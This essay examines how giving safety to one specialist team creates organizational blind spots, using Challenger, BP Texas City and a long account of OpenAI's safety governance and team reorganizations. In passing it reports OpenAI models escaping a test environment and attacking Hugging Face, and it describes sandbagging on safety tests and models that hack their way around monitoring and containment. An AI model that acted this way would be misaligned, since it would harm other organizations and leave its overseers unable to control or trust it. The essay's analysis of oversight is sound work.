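# Organizational blind spots when one specialist team is responsible for safety

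## What does it mean for one team to own safety?

Companies that handle dangerous technology, such as oil refiners, airlines and developers of advanced AI systems, must decide who looks for what could go wrong. Many set up a dedicated team. Others leave the job to the managers and engineers who build and run the product, and many do some of each. The choice affects cost and speed, and it may also affect which dangers anyone in the company sees. An organizational blind spot is a kind of risk that an organization repeatedly misses because of its structure, even though someone in it could have seen the signs.

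Research on the subject comes mostly from older industries and professions. It covers workplace safety officers, compliance and privacy departments, and red teams, which attack or probe a system, plan or product to find its weaknesses. AI companies now also have to decide whether to make one team responsible for safety, and at least one, OpenAI, has broken up and rebuilt its safety teams more than once.

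### Three arrangements

A specialist function is a team or department whose main job is safety, compliance or risk, and which is separate from the line. The line is the managers and staff who build, operate or sell the product and answer for its results. In a company that cooks lunches for forty schools, for example, the cooks, buyers, drivers and kitchen managers are the line, and the three-person food-safety office is a specialist function.

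In a centralized model, one specialist team is responsible for identifying and assessing risks for the whole organization. At the lunch company, the food-safety office decides what counts as a hazard, inspects the kitchens and gives the cooks a checklist to follow. In a distributed model, each line team owns the risks of its own work. The buyers worry about suppliers, the cooks about undercooked chicken and the drivers about vans that stand in the sun, and there is no food-safety office. In a hybrid model, line teams own their risks, while a specialist team sets standards, checks the work and receives warnings. The cooks still have to worry about the chicken, but the office sets the temperature it must reach, tests it on unannounced visits and takes calls from cooks who have concerns.

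Organization charts are a poor guide to which model a company uses in practice. A company may assign safety to a central office on paper while the cooks spot most of the problems. It may also put up posters saying safety is everyone's job while everyone waits for the office to act.

The word "own" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a team does the safety work, which includes inspecting, testing and writing the assessments. It can mean that the team is accountable, so that its head has to answer for it if a child falls ill. Or it can mean that the team has the power to stop something, for example to pull a dish from the menu without asking the head of operations. A team often has one of these without the others. The food-safety office may carry out every inspection and take the blame for every outbreak, and still be unable to keep a tray of rice off a van. A kitchen manager who has never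 read a hazard assessment may have that power.

They also affect what people notice in different ways. Doing the work determines what people pay attention to. Accountability gives them a reason to look beyond the checklist, or to stick to it, since an inspector who has ticked every box has a defence if something goes wrong. The power to stop something matters mainly after someone has seen the danger, but people may stop giving warnings if they expect nothing to come of them. Much also depends on the reporting line, the chain of managers a person answers to, because those managers set the person's pay, tasks and promotion. For example, an inspector whose boss runs the kitchens has a reason to report that the kitchens are in good order.

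### What a warning has to get through

Suppose a supplier changes the recipe of a sauce to include sesame. To prevent harm, someone must notice that the label on the tub looks different and recognize that sesame can kill an allergic child. That person must then escalate the warning to someone with the authority to act, who must act on it. A failure at any of these steps has the same result in the dining hall, but only a failure to notice or recognize the risk is a blind spot. If the storekeeper reads the label, understands it and calls the head of operations, who serves the sauce anyway because lunch is in twenty minutes, the failure is a manager's bad decision about a known risk, and a more observant inspector would have made no difference.

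Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Executives' Perceptual Filters*, similarly divide perception into noticing and sensemaking. Noticing means sorting stimuli into signal and noise, and sensemaking means placing the signal in a framework that gives it meaning. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, because what people already believe affects what they notice.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 involved both sorts of failure. A seal in one of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters failed after a freezing night, and all seven crew members died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials pushed back. Starbuck and Milliken recount that on the morning of the launch, a crew sent to inspect the ice on the shuttle and launch pad noticed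 very low temperatures on the boosters. They did not report them because the boosters' temperature was not relevant to their assignment.

People who look for blind spots after an accident tend to find them. Starbuck and Milliken argue that investigators who know the outcome was bad infer that a wrong action caused it, that a flawed analysis led to the action, and that a faulty perception led to the analysis. People at NASA had bent the same rules and held the same kinds of discussion before earlier flights that returned safely, and no participant called any of it a mistake at the time. A single missed sign is therefore weak evidence against an organizational structure. This makes the word "repeatedly" important in the definition of a blind spot, along with the condition that someone could have seen the signs at the time.

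### How a single owner could narrow the view

Putting one team in charge of safety could narrow what a company notices in four ways: through the team's remit and metrics, its place in the flow of information, its effect on everyone else, and its members' professional training.

A remit is the list of risks and tasks a team is formally responsible for. No organization can monitor everything, and Starbuck and Milliken observe that when executives assign people to watch certain things, they turn the rest into background without deciding to. Metrics narrow attention further. When the managers of Facit, which made mechanical calculators, wanted to assess the threat from electronic ones, they had their salesmen ask Facit's customers. The customers almost unanimously preferred mechanical calculators, even as their number collapsed, presumably because people who preferred electronic ones had stopped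 being customers. Safety metrics can mislead in the same way. At BP's Texas City refinery, managers took reassurance from low injury rates before an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. Line teams have remits and metrics too, so they can have the same blind spots. But when several departments keep their own lists of risks, one list may cover a gap in another, which can't happen when the whole company relies on a single list.

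A central safety team can have blind spots because it stands outside the work and learns about much of it second-hand. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this problem structural secrecy. She argues that ordinary features of a large organization keep people from knowing what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. The division of labour leaves knowledge in separate units, technical language shuts out people from other specialties, and managers at each level shorten reports before sending them up. At NASA, the engineers who worked on the booster seals condensed their findings for one review after another, so senior officials saw conclusions with much of the doubt removed. NASA's own safety staff were not much better informed, because they depended on the engineers for most of what they knew about the seals.

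Formal reports can be inaccurate as well as incomplete. Starbuck and Milliken describe a division of the Koppers Company that bought a computer system in the late 1950s to report on its plants' daily stocks and output. The data contained large errors, including deliberate misstatements by the plants. Headquarters never found out because almost nobody there read the reports, and the production schedulers telephoned the plants every day instead. A safety office that relied on the reports alone would have had little accurate information about the plants.

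Having a safety team can also make everyone outside it less attentive. Once a food-safety office exists, a cook may stop reading labels, reasonably assuming that it is now someone else's job. Even if the office is excellent, the company could notice less than before because staff in its forty kitchens no longer keep an eye out for problems. Organizations can bring this on themselves. The Challenger ice crew fits a pattern that Starbuck and Milliken describe, in which organizations discourage subordinates from reporting observations outside their duties and superiors tend to ignore such reports when they do arrive.

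### Do people see what their department trained them to see?

The remaining route is professional training. In a famous experiment, published in 1958 as *Selective Perception*, DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon had 23 executives from one large manufacturing firm read a case of about 10,000 words on another company, Castengo Steel. The instructor reminded the executives to think as the head of a whole company would. Each then wrote down the most important problem facing Castengo, the one a new president should deal with first. Five of the six sales executives (83 percent) named sales, against five of the other 17 (29 percent). Four of the five production executives (80 percent) named the need to clarify the company's organization, against four of the other 18 (22 percent). Three executives named human relations, and all three had jobs that dealt with it in some form (public relations, industrial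 relations and the medical department).

Retellings have exaggerated the result. *Barriers to accurate social perception*, an OpenStax textbook chapter, says that production managers focused on production problems "to the exclusion of other problems" and that accountants were just as exclusive. In fact, three of the four accounting executives named sales. The sample was also so small that if two of the sales executives had answered differently, the gap of 83 to 29 percent would have been 50 to 29. The experiment is better evidence of what people put first than of what they fail to see, because Dearborn and Simon asked for only one problem. An executive who wrote "sales" may have noticed the muddled organization and ranked it lower.

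Later studies did not cleanly replicate the finding. Walsh (1988), in *Selectivity and selective perception*, measured managers' entire work histories and their belief structures, then tested how they handled information in a loosely defined decision problem. The managers "did not emerge as simple-minded information processors." Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, studied top executives in the field rather than in a classroom. They found that the departments the executives had worked in had no effect on which changes they perceived in their organizations' environments.

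In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) replicated both the 1958 experiment and Walsh's. They attributed the conflict between the two to procedure, because managers perceive more broadly when encouraged to identify more problems. But they still found relationships between managers' areas of experience and their perceptions, most of them negative. They suggested that a career in one function may produce "selective imperception," a tendency to overlook certain things, as well as a tendency to notice others.

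This line of research calls for some caution. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Starbuck and Mezias (1996) reviewed the few studies that had checked managers' perceptions against outside measures and concluded that the errors might come from the managers or from the researchers' methods. When they themselves asked executives to place their firms on a scale from "organic" to "mechanistic," one wrote back to ask whether they meant growing the product or making it. Still, an older review they summarize found that people's views of their own firm seemed to vary with their jobs and rank.

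My reading of the balance would be too generous to the textbook version if it stopped at 1958.

The later studies support the weaker claim that people's training influences what they rank first and perhaps what they leave out, and that this influence shrinks when someone asks them for a longer list. A safety team's answer is therefore more likely to reflect its home discipline when it is asked for the single top risk than when it is asked for ten.

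### The case for a specialist owner

Training also has benefits. Starbuck and Milliken note that people who work in a domain for long enough become more sensitive to subtle changes in it, even as they stop noticing its familiar parts. According to them, two amateur astronomers who specialized in spotting comets found the great majority of the known ones, presumably because professional astronomers preferred to do other things. A cook with two hundred lunches to send out also has other priorities, so a company that wants someone to look for rare dangers may have to pay a person to do nothing else.

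Some risks also can't be seen from a single kitchen. If one child at each of nine schools has a stomach ache, no kitchen manager has reason to suspect an outbreak, but an office that keeps all nine records can see one. And if nobody is responsible for a risk, everyone may miss it. In the distributed version of the lunch company, the buyer assumes the kitchens read the labels, the kitchens assume the buyer checked the recipe, and nobody catches the sesame.

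Whether one specialist catches more than several ordinary workers depends partly on whether the workers tend to miss the same things. Suppose that a cook overlooks a certain sign half the time, and that five cooks each get an independent look at it. All five will miss it about 3 percent of the time (0.5 multiplied by itself five times), so a specialist looking alone would have to miss it even less often to do better. But cooks with the same training, the same boss and the same midday rush are not independent. If they all tend to miss the same things, five will catch little more than one would, and a specialist who misses the sign one time in ten is a large improvement. The comparison also assumes that the company must choose between the cooks and the specialist. If the cooks keep looking after the specialist arrives, the specialist's checks add to theirs.

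## How do AI companies divide responsibility for safety?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a useful example of what owning safety means in practice because it has published its procedure for deciding whether a model is safe to release and reorganized its safety staff at least five times between May 2024 and July 2026. Its arrangements are not evidence of who decides what at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Microsoft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) draws partly on a Meta framework for its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and its reports on each model parallel those in Anthropic's policy. But companies that produce similar reports can still give the decision to very different people.

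### Who can stop a release?

Preparedness is OpenAI's name for its work on catastrophic risks from its models. In the framework that governs this work, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

Before OpenAI releases a frontier model (one of its most capable), staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone troubleshoot the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from different parts of the company, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can help an expert develop a highly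 dangerous new one. If the test results are inconclusive, the group can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert red teams.

If a model is over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report that describes the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others.

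All of this is advice, and the group cannot block a release. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and appoints the group's members and chair. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster," so leaders can go ahead without waiting for its view.

OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the company's leaders. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee with authority to delay launches, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee has formal power, but it has to learn of a problem before it can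 act, and most of what it learns probably comes from the managers it oversees. NASA's senior officials had the same difficulty with the booster seals.

OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for training on September 28, 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. These guidelines cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable, and the aviation and nuclear industries already use them. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn covered the guidelines in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜. Under the guidelines, someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk in a "dissent report", and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety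 and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

The power to stop a training run is therefore spread more widely than the power to stop a release. The dissent report matters more for blind spots, though, because the dissenter's only task is to notice what the first team missed. OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration, and it was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

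| Task at OpenAI | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | Evaluation staff, with outside testers in some cases |
| Judge whether it has crossed a threshold | Safety Advisory Group |
| Recommend safeguards or release | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decide on release | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Review that decision | Safety and Security Committee of the board |
| Reverse that decision | Board of directors |
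| Challenge the safety case for a training run (2026 guidelines) | A member of another team |
| Veto a training run (2026 guidelines) | Research head or vice president, head of safety, or chief scientist, each alone |

### From Superalignment to the 2026 merger

The people who do safety work have moved around a lot. In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to safely build AI smarter than humans, and pledged it 20 percent of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." The newsletter Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never received the promised computing power.

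OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at OpenAI, and the company moved the team's work into other departments. He gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI.

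Altman announced a third team, Mission Alignment, on September 25, 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. It overlapped with AGI Readiness by a few weeks. Its purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, a much vaguer job than testing models for dangerous abilities. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams in early 2026 and gave Achiam the title of "chief futurist."

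In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under one leader, the technology news site TNW reported in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Chen said the merger was meant to make safety work part of model development and give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

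These teams did different jobs, so their closures were not repeats of the same event. Superalignment did long-range technical research. AGI Readiness, judging by its name and its leader's parting remarks, studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Neither team was responsible for approving models for release. Closing them could still narrow the range of dangers OpenAI notices, because a team that doesn't have to approve launches has time to study dangers unrelated to any current product. Staff who moved to other teams may have kept looking for such dangers, but they would have had to do so alongside their new team's work.

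### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks. This happened at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to TNW's follow-up, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams and gave streamlining as its reason.

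An OpenAI spokesperson denied a Financial Times report, telling TNW on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety.

Both sides agree that OpenAI now has one senior person responsible for biological risks and another for cyber risks. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The two sides disagree partly about whether several specialists who report to the same boss still make up a team.

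The division of responsibility also depends on where safety specialists sit in the company. TNW wrote that the decision on a dangerous model at OpenAI now lay with senior people inside the teams that ship the product. If so, OpenAI has moved toward distributing responsibility for safety. But if the same people answer to the head of safety, as OpenAI's spokesperson said, they still belong to a specialist function that has divided its work by subject.

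The change may also have been smaller than it looked. In April 2025, just after Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of Preparedness, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the work was already distributed across several teams. The company had put governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. It had either rebuilt a central team by then or appointed a head for work still spread across several teams.

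In a complaint from the same period, a former employee wrote to Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them. This is a single anonymous account, but it describes a problem that an organization chart wouldn't show, since every promise might have had an owner without anyone else knowing who it was.

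Splitting the work by subject can miss dangers that cross subjects. In an example from the 2025 framework, a model that is good at hacking and can also act for long periods without direction might get around the monitoring and containment that OpenAI relies on, and the company could then lose its ability to track every other risk. A cyber specialist might see the hacking score and a self-improvement specialist might see that the model works well alone, without either being alarmed. Someone has to combine their findings, and at OpenAI that job seems to fall to Jain and the Safety Advisory Group.

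### Which harms are on the list?

The framework also determines what these specialists look for. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and a way to measure the abilities involved. The harm must be severe and "net new," meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of, say, 2021. Its effects must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

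There are sensible reasons for each criterion, and a company that tried to track every risk would do it badly. But the second criterion excludes any danger that nobody yet knows how to test, however severe. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a list of "Research Categories," which it studies but which are not enough on their own to delay a release. They include nuclear and radiological threats, and "sandbagging," in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use. The list still leaves out risks that nobody has thought of yet.

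The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, set up a dedicated workstream to look for "unknown unknowns." The 2025 version has no such workstream. It instead calls for a broad risk assessment, drawing on internal research and outside experts, and periodic reviews of the risk categories. People may still do the same searching as part of that work, but it is no longer a separate task that someone could fail to do.

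OpenAI's handling of persuasion shows how a company can stop tracking a risk and later resume. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but removed it in April 2025, on the grounds that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI moved this work to the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), bans on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

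A year later a similar risk returned under another name. In May 2026 the company published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document meant to meet the requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It names four categories:

- Cyber offense, which means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from attacks or accidents.
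- Harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and interference in elections.
- Loss of control, where people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The new framework also sets a much lower severity threshold than the Preparedness Framework. It covers cases where a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework remains in force, and OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

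OpenAI does not give every risk on its list the same scrutiny. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for three of the categories, and sets out three tiers of dangerous capability for them. It has no such tiers for the fourth, manipulation, and calls its approach there exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. That may be right, since an influence campaign depends on who runs it and whom it targets, but it also means that OpenAI expects to notice much of this harm after it has begun.

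Other harms fall outside all four categories. Suppose a chatbot makes thousands of lonely teenagers slightly more isolated, or gives slightly worse advice to job applicants with foreign names. No single incident kills 50 people, the damage builds slowly, and it may be too diffuse for anyone to attribute to the model. OpenAI has said that its safety work covers many harms below the severe threshold, that it studies its models' effects on emotional well-being, and that it tries to prevent bias in its products. It also runs a security and privacy program. But neither framework names the people responsible for these harms, or assigns a committee to weigh them before a release as the Safety Advisory Group weighs a biological threat. People inside the company may know who is responsible, but an outsider would have to ask.

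Even for the four listed categories, the 2026 document assigns responsibility mainly to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union. The document refers readers to the appendix of the 2025 framework for how decisions are made. It lists who may propose changes to the framework: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and Preparedness, the chiefs of security and compliance, the general counsel and executive leadership. An engineer who spots a new kind of danger would have to persuade one of them to propose a change. Any employee can report a breach of the Preparedness Framework or a concern about how the company is implementing it, but a danger that the framework doesn't cover may not seem to qualify as either.

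In August 2026, OpenAI said it was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework because the original was out of date for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Should safety staff sit with the people who build?

Chen argues for the July merger because a safety team inside research can object while a model's design is still open. A team that first sees a model when it is nearly finished can ask for a delay or another filter, but it is too late to suggest a different way of training. A team inside research can also see the work directly, which matters if Vaughan was right that each summary sent up through an organization loses some of the doubt. In the merger's favour, TNW added that a central safety function can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on,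 while those who write the assessments work at a distance from the models.

Critics of the merger argue, according to TNW, that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports directly to top leadership. The September guidelines partly address this by letting the head of safety veto a training run even when the research leaders want it. But in the structure Chen announced, the safety teams report to the vice president of research and safety, so a head of safety who used the veto might be stopping a run that her own boss had approved. The guidelines also hold the leaders in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to care about safety but also a reason to hope that nobody finds a problem.

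Much of this dispute is about what happens after someone notices a danger. Independence matters more if the main worry is that managers will learn of a danger and go ahead anyway, but the case for integration is stronger if the worry is that nobody will notice it, since people who work closely with the model can observe more. The two problems are related, because researchers who expect to lose every argument about a launch may stop looking for dangers.

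Later events fit both views. In August 2026, after the merger, OpenAI slowed work on its next model and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tightened its controls. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. So the merged organization could recognize a danger and hold back. But it did so soon after its models had attacked another company, when outsiders were watching closely. A danger with no victim to complain about it would be a harder test. TNW also noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision.

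David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He thought that going straight from one launch to the next left too little time for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, moving the safety staff to another part of the organization would do little to help them notice problems, because they would be just as short of time there.

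### Talking to outsiders

Specialists can also make up for a narrow remit by talking to people who work outside it. That practice became part of a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking a story to the press or dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow. They wrote that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The company was still developing its policies at the time, and they said Korbak made every effort to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says board members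 and senior executives knew about this work. Wang's case involved a sensitive email in an executive's inbox, which she says she opened by accident and reported within minutes.

Outsiders can't settle who is right from a letter by one side. A company that holds dangerous technology has good reason to control what employees share outside it, and an employee can break a rule in good faith. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral, sided with the researchers in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* and treated the firings as a warning against leaving AI companies to regulate themselves.

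The dispute shows how much a safety team's view of risks can depend on informal contacts. Korbak and colleagues wrote that safety staff rely on close work with outside experts to decide how to deal with the risks they see. They also said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, because conduct that had seemed normal a month earlier could now get them fired. This is the judgment of three people with a grievance, and nobody has published a survey of the staff who remained. But whoever was right about the firings, cautious employees will have fewer conversations if they can't tell which ones are allowed.

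The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent auditors work inside the company, and to set clear rules for employees who deal with outside safety organizations. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce had begun such work. The arrangements include protocols for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes. Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR, but so far it has not.

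## Which risks do workplace safety officers notice?

Companies have employed safety officers since the early 1900s, so researchers have a much longer record to study than any AI company can offer. Safety officers, who may have titles such as safety adviser or health and safety manager, work to prevent injury and illness on building sites and in factories and refineries. They can usually advise line managers but not give them orders.

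### What do they do all day?

In the largest survey of the profession, Hale and Guldenmund gave a 169-item questionnaire to 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) reports that most respondents in every country did the same 22 tasks, including assessing workplace risks, writing procedures, checking that people followed them, carrying out inspections and investigating accidents.

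For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and an embedded researcher watched the work for more than 240 hours. They then sorted the professionals' tasks by purpose into four kinds. Physical safety work changes the job itself, for example by fitting a guard to a saw. Administrative safety work produces rules, forms and records. Demonstrated safety work shows regulators, clients and other outsiders that the company is safe. Social safety work shows people inside the company that it cares about safety, as when a manager opens a meeting with a reminder about ladders.

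Provan and colleagues found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work. They report an "absence" of work directed at reducing the risks to workers, and the professionals often could not say what a task was supposed to achieve. Line managers' objectives took priority over the professionals' advice. The professionals also found it hard to change the physical work, presumably because changes such as adding a guard to a saw cost money and slow the work, and line managers control the budget and the schedule.

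The researchers studied only twelve professionals and recorded what they were trying to do, not which hazards they missed. A written procedure can also prevent a saw injury. But an officer who spends most of the week on records will learn about most hazards that way.

Safety professionals seem to be aware that safety paperwork can distract people from the dangers of an operation. For *Benefactor or burden*, Provan, Dekker and Rae (2018) interviewed 13 senior safety professionals at a large energy company, who saw this risk but also thought the paperwork was important. Rae and Provan (2019) go further in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, arguing that the activities companies call safety work are mainly a performance, and that preventing injuries is only part of their purpose.

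The Safety and Health Innovation Network's literature review, *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), cites evidence on which hazards get attention. An Australian survey published in 2006 found that safety staff spent considerably more time on protective equipment and procedures than on the design and planning of work. Researchers in Québec found that managers often asked safety staff about specific technical matters but rarely consulted them before buying a machine. A 2017 study found that safety staff seldom dealt with psychosocial risks, such as stress from an excessive workload.

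These studies come from different countries and decades, and the Australian one is old, but they suggest that safety staff spend more time on hazards they can address with a helmet or a rule than on hazards that managers create when they design the work. It is harder to tell whether safety staff miss the hazards in work design or notice them but have no say in the design. Lack of influence is probably at least part of the problem, since 44 percent of safety professionals in a French survey that the review cites said they were excluded from management committee meetings.

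A safety officer's work also depends on the company. Provan, Dekker and Rae (2017), in *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs*, reviewed more than 100 publications and found 25 factors that shape the role. Some are institutional, such as the law and how a company measures safety. Others are relational, such as an officer's standing with line managers, or individual, such as the officer's knowledge and beliefs. They also found very little research based on observing or questioning safety professionals.

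Van Wassenhove, Foussard and colleagues (2022) had safety students interview safety professionals for *A qualitative survey of factors shaping the role of a safety professional*. All 25 factors came up in the interviews, and many depended on one another. In one case, regulation made managers keen to demonstrate compliance. They passed this expectation on to their safety staff, who then concentrated on proving that the company complied.

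A list of 25 factors is too long to work well as a theory, and neither study ranks the factors. But measurement deserves a closer look, because a company can change what its safety staff and managers watch for just by changing what it counts.

### What did BP count at Texas City?

On the morning of March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for gasoline. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours with the drain valve closed. A miscalibrated gauge showed less than nine feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet, and a high-level alarm did not go off.

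Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened the relief valves below. The liquid ran into a disposal system from the 1950s that vented straight into the air. A safer design would have burned off the vapour in a flare. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around office trailers, the nearest of which was 121 feet from the drum under the stack, and injured 180 other people. The workers had just come back from a lunch celebrating an excellent injury record, according to Insurance Journal.

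That record was about personal safety, which means preventing individual injuries such as falls. The explosion was a failure of process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases from the plant itself. BP measured the first much more carefully than the second. Its main number was the recordable injury rate:

injury rate = (recordable injuries × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

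The rate is per 200,000 hours because 100 full-time employees work that many hours in a year. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, leaves deaths out of this rate. BP included them but gave a death the same weight as an injury, so a death raised the rate no more than a broken finger did. A cloud of flammable vapour that drifted away without igniting didn't raise the rate.

BP's safety policy required its refineries to report deaths, days away from work, recordable injuries and illnesses. They also reported oil spills and chemical releases, but environmental rules set the reporting thresholds, and BP counted oil spills as environmental performance. The policy required no explicit measures of process safety, such as the share of alarms tested on time. Safety campaigns, goals and rewards at the Texas City refinery also focused on personal safety.

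Staff at each of several management layers then merged the numbers with other refineries' figures before passing them up. The 2004 report to BP's chief executive described "real advancements" in safety across the refining and marketing business but left out three major incidents at Texas City that year, in which three people had died. So the reports that reached executives lacked process safety data and could omit even deaths.

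As injury rates improved, BP's executives said they thought safety was heading in the right direction. Falls and explosions may have some causes in common, since a careless site is likely to have more of both. But the explosion at Texas City depended on a bad gauge, an outdated disposal system and a study of the relief valves that was 13 years overdue, none of which a campaign about handrails would have fixed. Injuries also happen often enough for a company to measure them every year, while a plant can deteriorate for a decade before it explodes.

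At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that relying too much on injury rates had made BP worse at recognizing process safety risks. It also warned that people can become complacent and "forget to be afraid" after years without an accident.

OSHA had a similar problem. It concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, much the same measure BP used, and few of its inspectors were trained to examine a refinery for process hazards. This made OSHA less likely to catch the risks BP missed.

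### Who knew that the refinery was dangerous?

Many people did. In a statement on its findings, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) listed warnings from every year between 2002 and the explosion:

- In 2002, a new refinery manager found the infrastructure "in complete decline," and a follow-up study raised "serious concerns about the potential for a major site accident."
- In 2003, auditors rated the condition of the infrastructure as poor and found many overdue safety tasks.
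- In 2004, after the year's three major accidents, a survey of the refinery found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents."
- The safety plan for 2005 named as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months."

The last of these is the most quotable and perhaps the least informative. The refinery had averaged one death every 16 months over the 30 years before the explosion (23 in total), so whoever wrote the entry was predicting roughly the usual rate of deaths, and didn't mention an explosion.

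The unit's own history is better evidence. Flammable material had escaped from the same stack in eight earlier serious incidents, and the tower had run too full in most startups. The refinery investigated three of the eight releases according to the Board's statement, and none according to the summary of its full report. In 2002, BP engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but BP chose a cheaper option.

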